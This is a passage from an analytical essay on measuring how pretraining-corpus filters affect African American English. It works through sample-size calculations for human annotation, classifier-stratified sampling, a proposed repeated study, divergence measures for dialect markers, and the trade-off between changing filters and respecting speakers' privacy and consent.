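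HELM and *Paloma* both scored models on AAE tweets. HELM's results for 30 models in 2022 could have been a baseline, but the tweets were loaded incorrectly, so the results are hard to compare with anything later. The tweets also date from 2013, so a model trained mostly on recent text might predict them worse because slang has changed, even if it predicts current AAE better.

The longest series has no dialect labels. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides statistics on the internet domains in 96 Common Crawl releases before filtering, along with the web addresses of pages in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. If AAE speakers identified 500 sites where people often write in the dialect, an auditor could use the statistics to check whether those sites had become rarer in the crawls, and the addresses to check how many of their pages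 each corpus had kept. But the auditor would still need the text to measure the dialect itself, because a forum's members can change how they write while its address stays the same, and one domain on a large blogging platform covers millions of authors.

### How many documents people would have to read

Since classifiers make so many errors on rare dialects, the most trustworthy measurement would have AAE speakers read random documents from each corpus. Suppose the true share falls from 0.10% to 0.05% between two waves of a study. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of documents they need in each wave is

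n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The answer is about 47,000, of which about 47 would be in AAE in the first wave and 24 in the second. At a minute per document, one reader would need almost 800 hours for each wave. By comparison, Deas and colleagues' three annotators judged 1,054 texts. A fall from 0.10% to 0.09% would take about 1.5 million documents per wave.

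The readers would also have to be extremely accurate, because if they mistook one in a thousand non-AAE documents for AAE, they would add about 47 false cases to the 47 real ones. Two more people should therefore check every document that the first reader marks as AAE.

A classifier can reduce the work even if its scores are unreliable. Researchers run it on the whole corpus, divide the documents into groups by score, and have people read a larger fraction of the groups where AAE is more common. They then weight each group's result by its size. Let W be a group's share of the corpus and q the fraction of its documents in AAE. If the researchers divide the reading between the groups in the most efficient way, the required number becomes

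n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (A₁² + A₂²) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where A is the sum of W × √(q(1 − q)) over all the groups in a wave.

The table below uses the hypothetical classifier from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999. In the first wave it flags 800 of the 1,000 AAE documents in every million and misses 200. For the third row, suppose that 180 of those 200 have scores just below the threshold, in a group that makes up 1% of the corpus:

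| Which documents people read | Documents per wave |
|---|---|
| Random documents from the whole corpus | 47,000 |
| Flagged and unflagged documents, sampled separately | 10,600 |
| Flagged, just below the threshold, and low-scoring documents, sampled separately | 2,100 |
| Flagged documents only | 60 |

The sample sizes of 10,600 and 2,100 documents are too low, because the formula assumes that readers find enough AAE in every group to estimate how common it is. In the three-group design, about 1,400 of the 2,100 documents come from the low-scoring group, which has only 20 AAE documents per million, so readers would almost certainly find none there. If they did find one, the estimate for the whole corpus would rise by 0.07 percentage points, which is more than the decline the study was meant to detect.

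Finding none would not prove that the group is empty either. When *n* random documents contain no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 1,400 documents that is 0.21%, twice the assumed share of AAE in the whole corpus. To lower the limit to 0.01%, people would have to read 30,000 low-scoring documents and find no AAE. Sampling by score therefore saves a great deal of reading only after someone has read enough low-scoring documents to establish that they contain very little AAE.

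Researchers could read only the flagged documents, about 60 per wave, but they would then miss changes in the classifier's sensitivity. In this example, they would measure a fall from 0.08% to 0.04% and correctly conclude that AAE had halved. But if the true share stayed at 0.10% and sensitivity dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 because writers had adopted new spellings, the measured share would fall from 0.08% to 0.06%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that AAE had declined, and they could not discover the error because they would never see the AAE that the classifier had missed.

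Deas and colleagues' labels for C4 show how large the uncertainty can be. The labels imply that about 25,000 documents with classifier scores of 0.5 or more contain AAE features. If none of the roughly 220,000 unlabelled documents with lower scores contained AAE, documents with AAE would make up 0.007% of C4. If 45% did, the share would be 0.034%, about five times as much. Neither figure includes any AAE in documents the classifier did not flag.

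### A study that others could repeat

A repeated study would need to separate changes in the crawl, the filters, the classifier and the models. It could work as follows, with one wave a year:

1. **Keep the pages from before filtering.** Researchers take a large random sample from one Common Crawl release, extract the text with the same software every year, and store it. They then run an open developer's published filters on it. The before-and-after comparison gives the retention ratio for that year. Running each new version of the filters on the first year's pages as well shows whether the filters have changed their effect on AAE.
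2. **Run two classifiers.** One stays frozen for the whole study. The other learns from recent text, including some of the labels that AAE speakers produced in earlier waves. Both classify the pages from every year. If the frozen classifier shows a decline and the updated one does not, the likely explanation is that the language has changed.
3. **Collect new human labels.** In every wave, AAE speakers read documents from all score groups, including the lowest. Some documents from earlier years go into the pile without their dates, which shows whether the readers' own standards have shifted. The readers also judge whether a speaker of the dialect probably wrote each text, so that an increase in imitations does not count as a recovery.
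4. **Count markers.** Researchers report how often particular constructions and words occur per million words, before and after filtering.
5. **Test an open model family.** Researchers measure the base models from one laboratory whose corpora are public. They use a fixed set of dialect and standard texts and a new set written each year.
6. **Publish the raw counts.** Each report includes the number of documents flagged and the number examined in every file. Had Deas and colleagues' paper included these, readers could have worked out which figure for Olmo-mix was right.

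Researchers need both test sets because each has a weakness. A fixed set allows direct comparison, but developers of later models may train on it. A new set avoids that problem but may be easier or harder than the last. Researchers can correct for this by running the older models on the new set too. Suppose last year's model had a gap of 5 points between standard and AAE problems on last year's set, and this year's model has a gap of 4 points on the new one. If last year's model has a gap of only 3 points on the new set, then dialect affects the new problems less, and this year's model is worse than last year's when both are tested on the same problems. This correction works only if the older model is still available, which is a strong reason to use models that researchers can download.

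Three waves would take at least two years and cover only the developer that took part. A decline in AAE over those waves would not prove that losses compound. To prove that, researchers would also have to run the two-corpus experiment described earlier.

### Measuring drift in the markers

Zaghouani gives the most detailed published advice on step 4. Maintainers of a dialect resource should list dialect markers, such as distinctive words, word forms and spellings that reflect pronunciation, and have experts from the community check the list. They should then compare the markers' frequencies in each new version with a baseline. Zaghouani also recommends tracking the variety of dialect vocabulary, having people review any statistically significant change, and involving the community in deciding how much drift is acceptable.

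To compare the frequencies, Zaghouani suggests a measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the list of each marker's share of all marker occurrences in the baseline, Q the same list for the new version, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over all the markers. The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no markers in common.

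For example, suppose the inventory has only three entries:

| Marker | Baseline (P) | New version (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Dropped copula | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Spellings such as *talmbout* | 40% | 70% | 55% |

The divergence is about 0.075. Swapping the two versions would give the same number, so an auditor has to look at the individual markers to see that spellings have replaced grammar rather than the reverse.

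The measure also misses a uniform change in how common dialect markers are. If every marker became half as common, each one's share of the marker total would stay the same and the divergence would be 0. Adding a category for all other words hardly helps. If dialect markers fell from 0.10% to 0.05% of all words, the divergence would be only about 0.00006. The measure is good for detecting a change in the kind of dialect text, for instance from conversation to caricature, but detecting a change in the amount requires the frequency per million words.

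Small samples create the opposite problem by inflating the divergence, which can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above 0. CGEdit detects 17 markers in AAE. With that many markers and 100 marker occurrences in each version, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.06. Researchers can estimate this effect by randomly splitting the baseline into samples the size of the new one and comparing them with each other.

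### Whether to change filters before the evidence is in

The strongest reason not to wait for long-run evidence is that developers don't need to know the long-run trend to decide whether to keep a filter. C4's block list removed a much larger fraction of the documents flagged as AAE than of all documents. A developer who considers that unfair has a reason to replace the list even if AAE isn't declining across the web and losses don't compound. The wait could also be indefinite, because the companies with the most widely used models disclose the least about their data. Meanwhile, people who write in AAE use whatever models those companies release. Developers can later recover some lost text by refiltering old crawls, but not posts that were deleted before any crawler reached them.

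Those who want more evidence can point out that nobody has shown how training on the removed pages would affect a model. Judging by what annotators found in C4, loosening the filter would bring back spam, caricature and abuse along with ordinary conversation. The experiments with Québec French also showed that adding informal text does not reliably help.

Privacy and consent raise a different objection, which better measurements would not answer. Much everyday AAE online is personal conversation that people did not write to train commercial models. Zaghouani notes that some dialect communities face political risk, discrimination or cultural appropriation. Under Zaghouani's guidelines, communities would help decide what a resource covers and when to release it, and access would be restricted where safety or privacy requires it. Mozilla describes one such arrangement in New Zealand, where a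 broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Te reo Māori is a language rather than a dialect of English, but AAE speakers could reasonably want the same control. For a community that does not want companies to use its conversations, a low dialect share might be a good result.

However, an unequal filter is a poor way to protect privacy. C4's block list removed pages regardless of what their writers wanted, and it left most of the flagged AAE in the corpus. Developers did not ask people who wrote standard English pages for permission either. If consent is the concern, the remedy is to let writers in any dialect opt out.

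The repeated study would have its own privacy problems. An archive of pages labelled as AAE is also a list of people who probably speak it, and an author who deletes a post may not want researchers to keep a copy. Researchers could publish hashes and counts, as Han did, and delete pages on request. Each deletion would make the first wave slightly harder to reproduce, and restricting access to the archive would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

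On balance, developers have enough evidence to test and adjust their filters now. They already have their pages from before and after filtering, so they can have AAE speakers read a few hundred from each score group and see what kinds of writing a filter removes. This would not measure AAE's total share precisely, but it could reveal an obviously bad rule, and if a filter change does harm, a developer can reverse it in the next corpus. The case for gathering large new collections of private or semi-private conversation is much weaker. Developers can't easily remove a person's words from a trained model, so they should get the speakers' agreement first.
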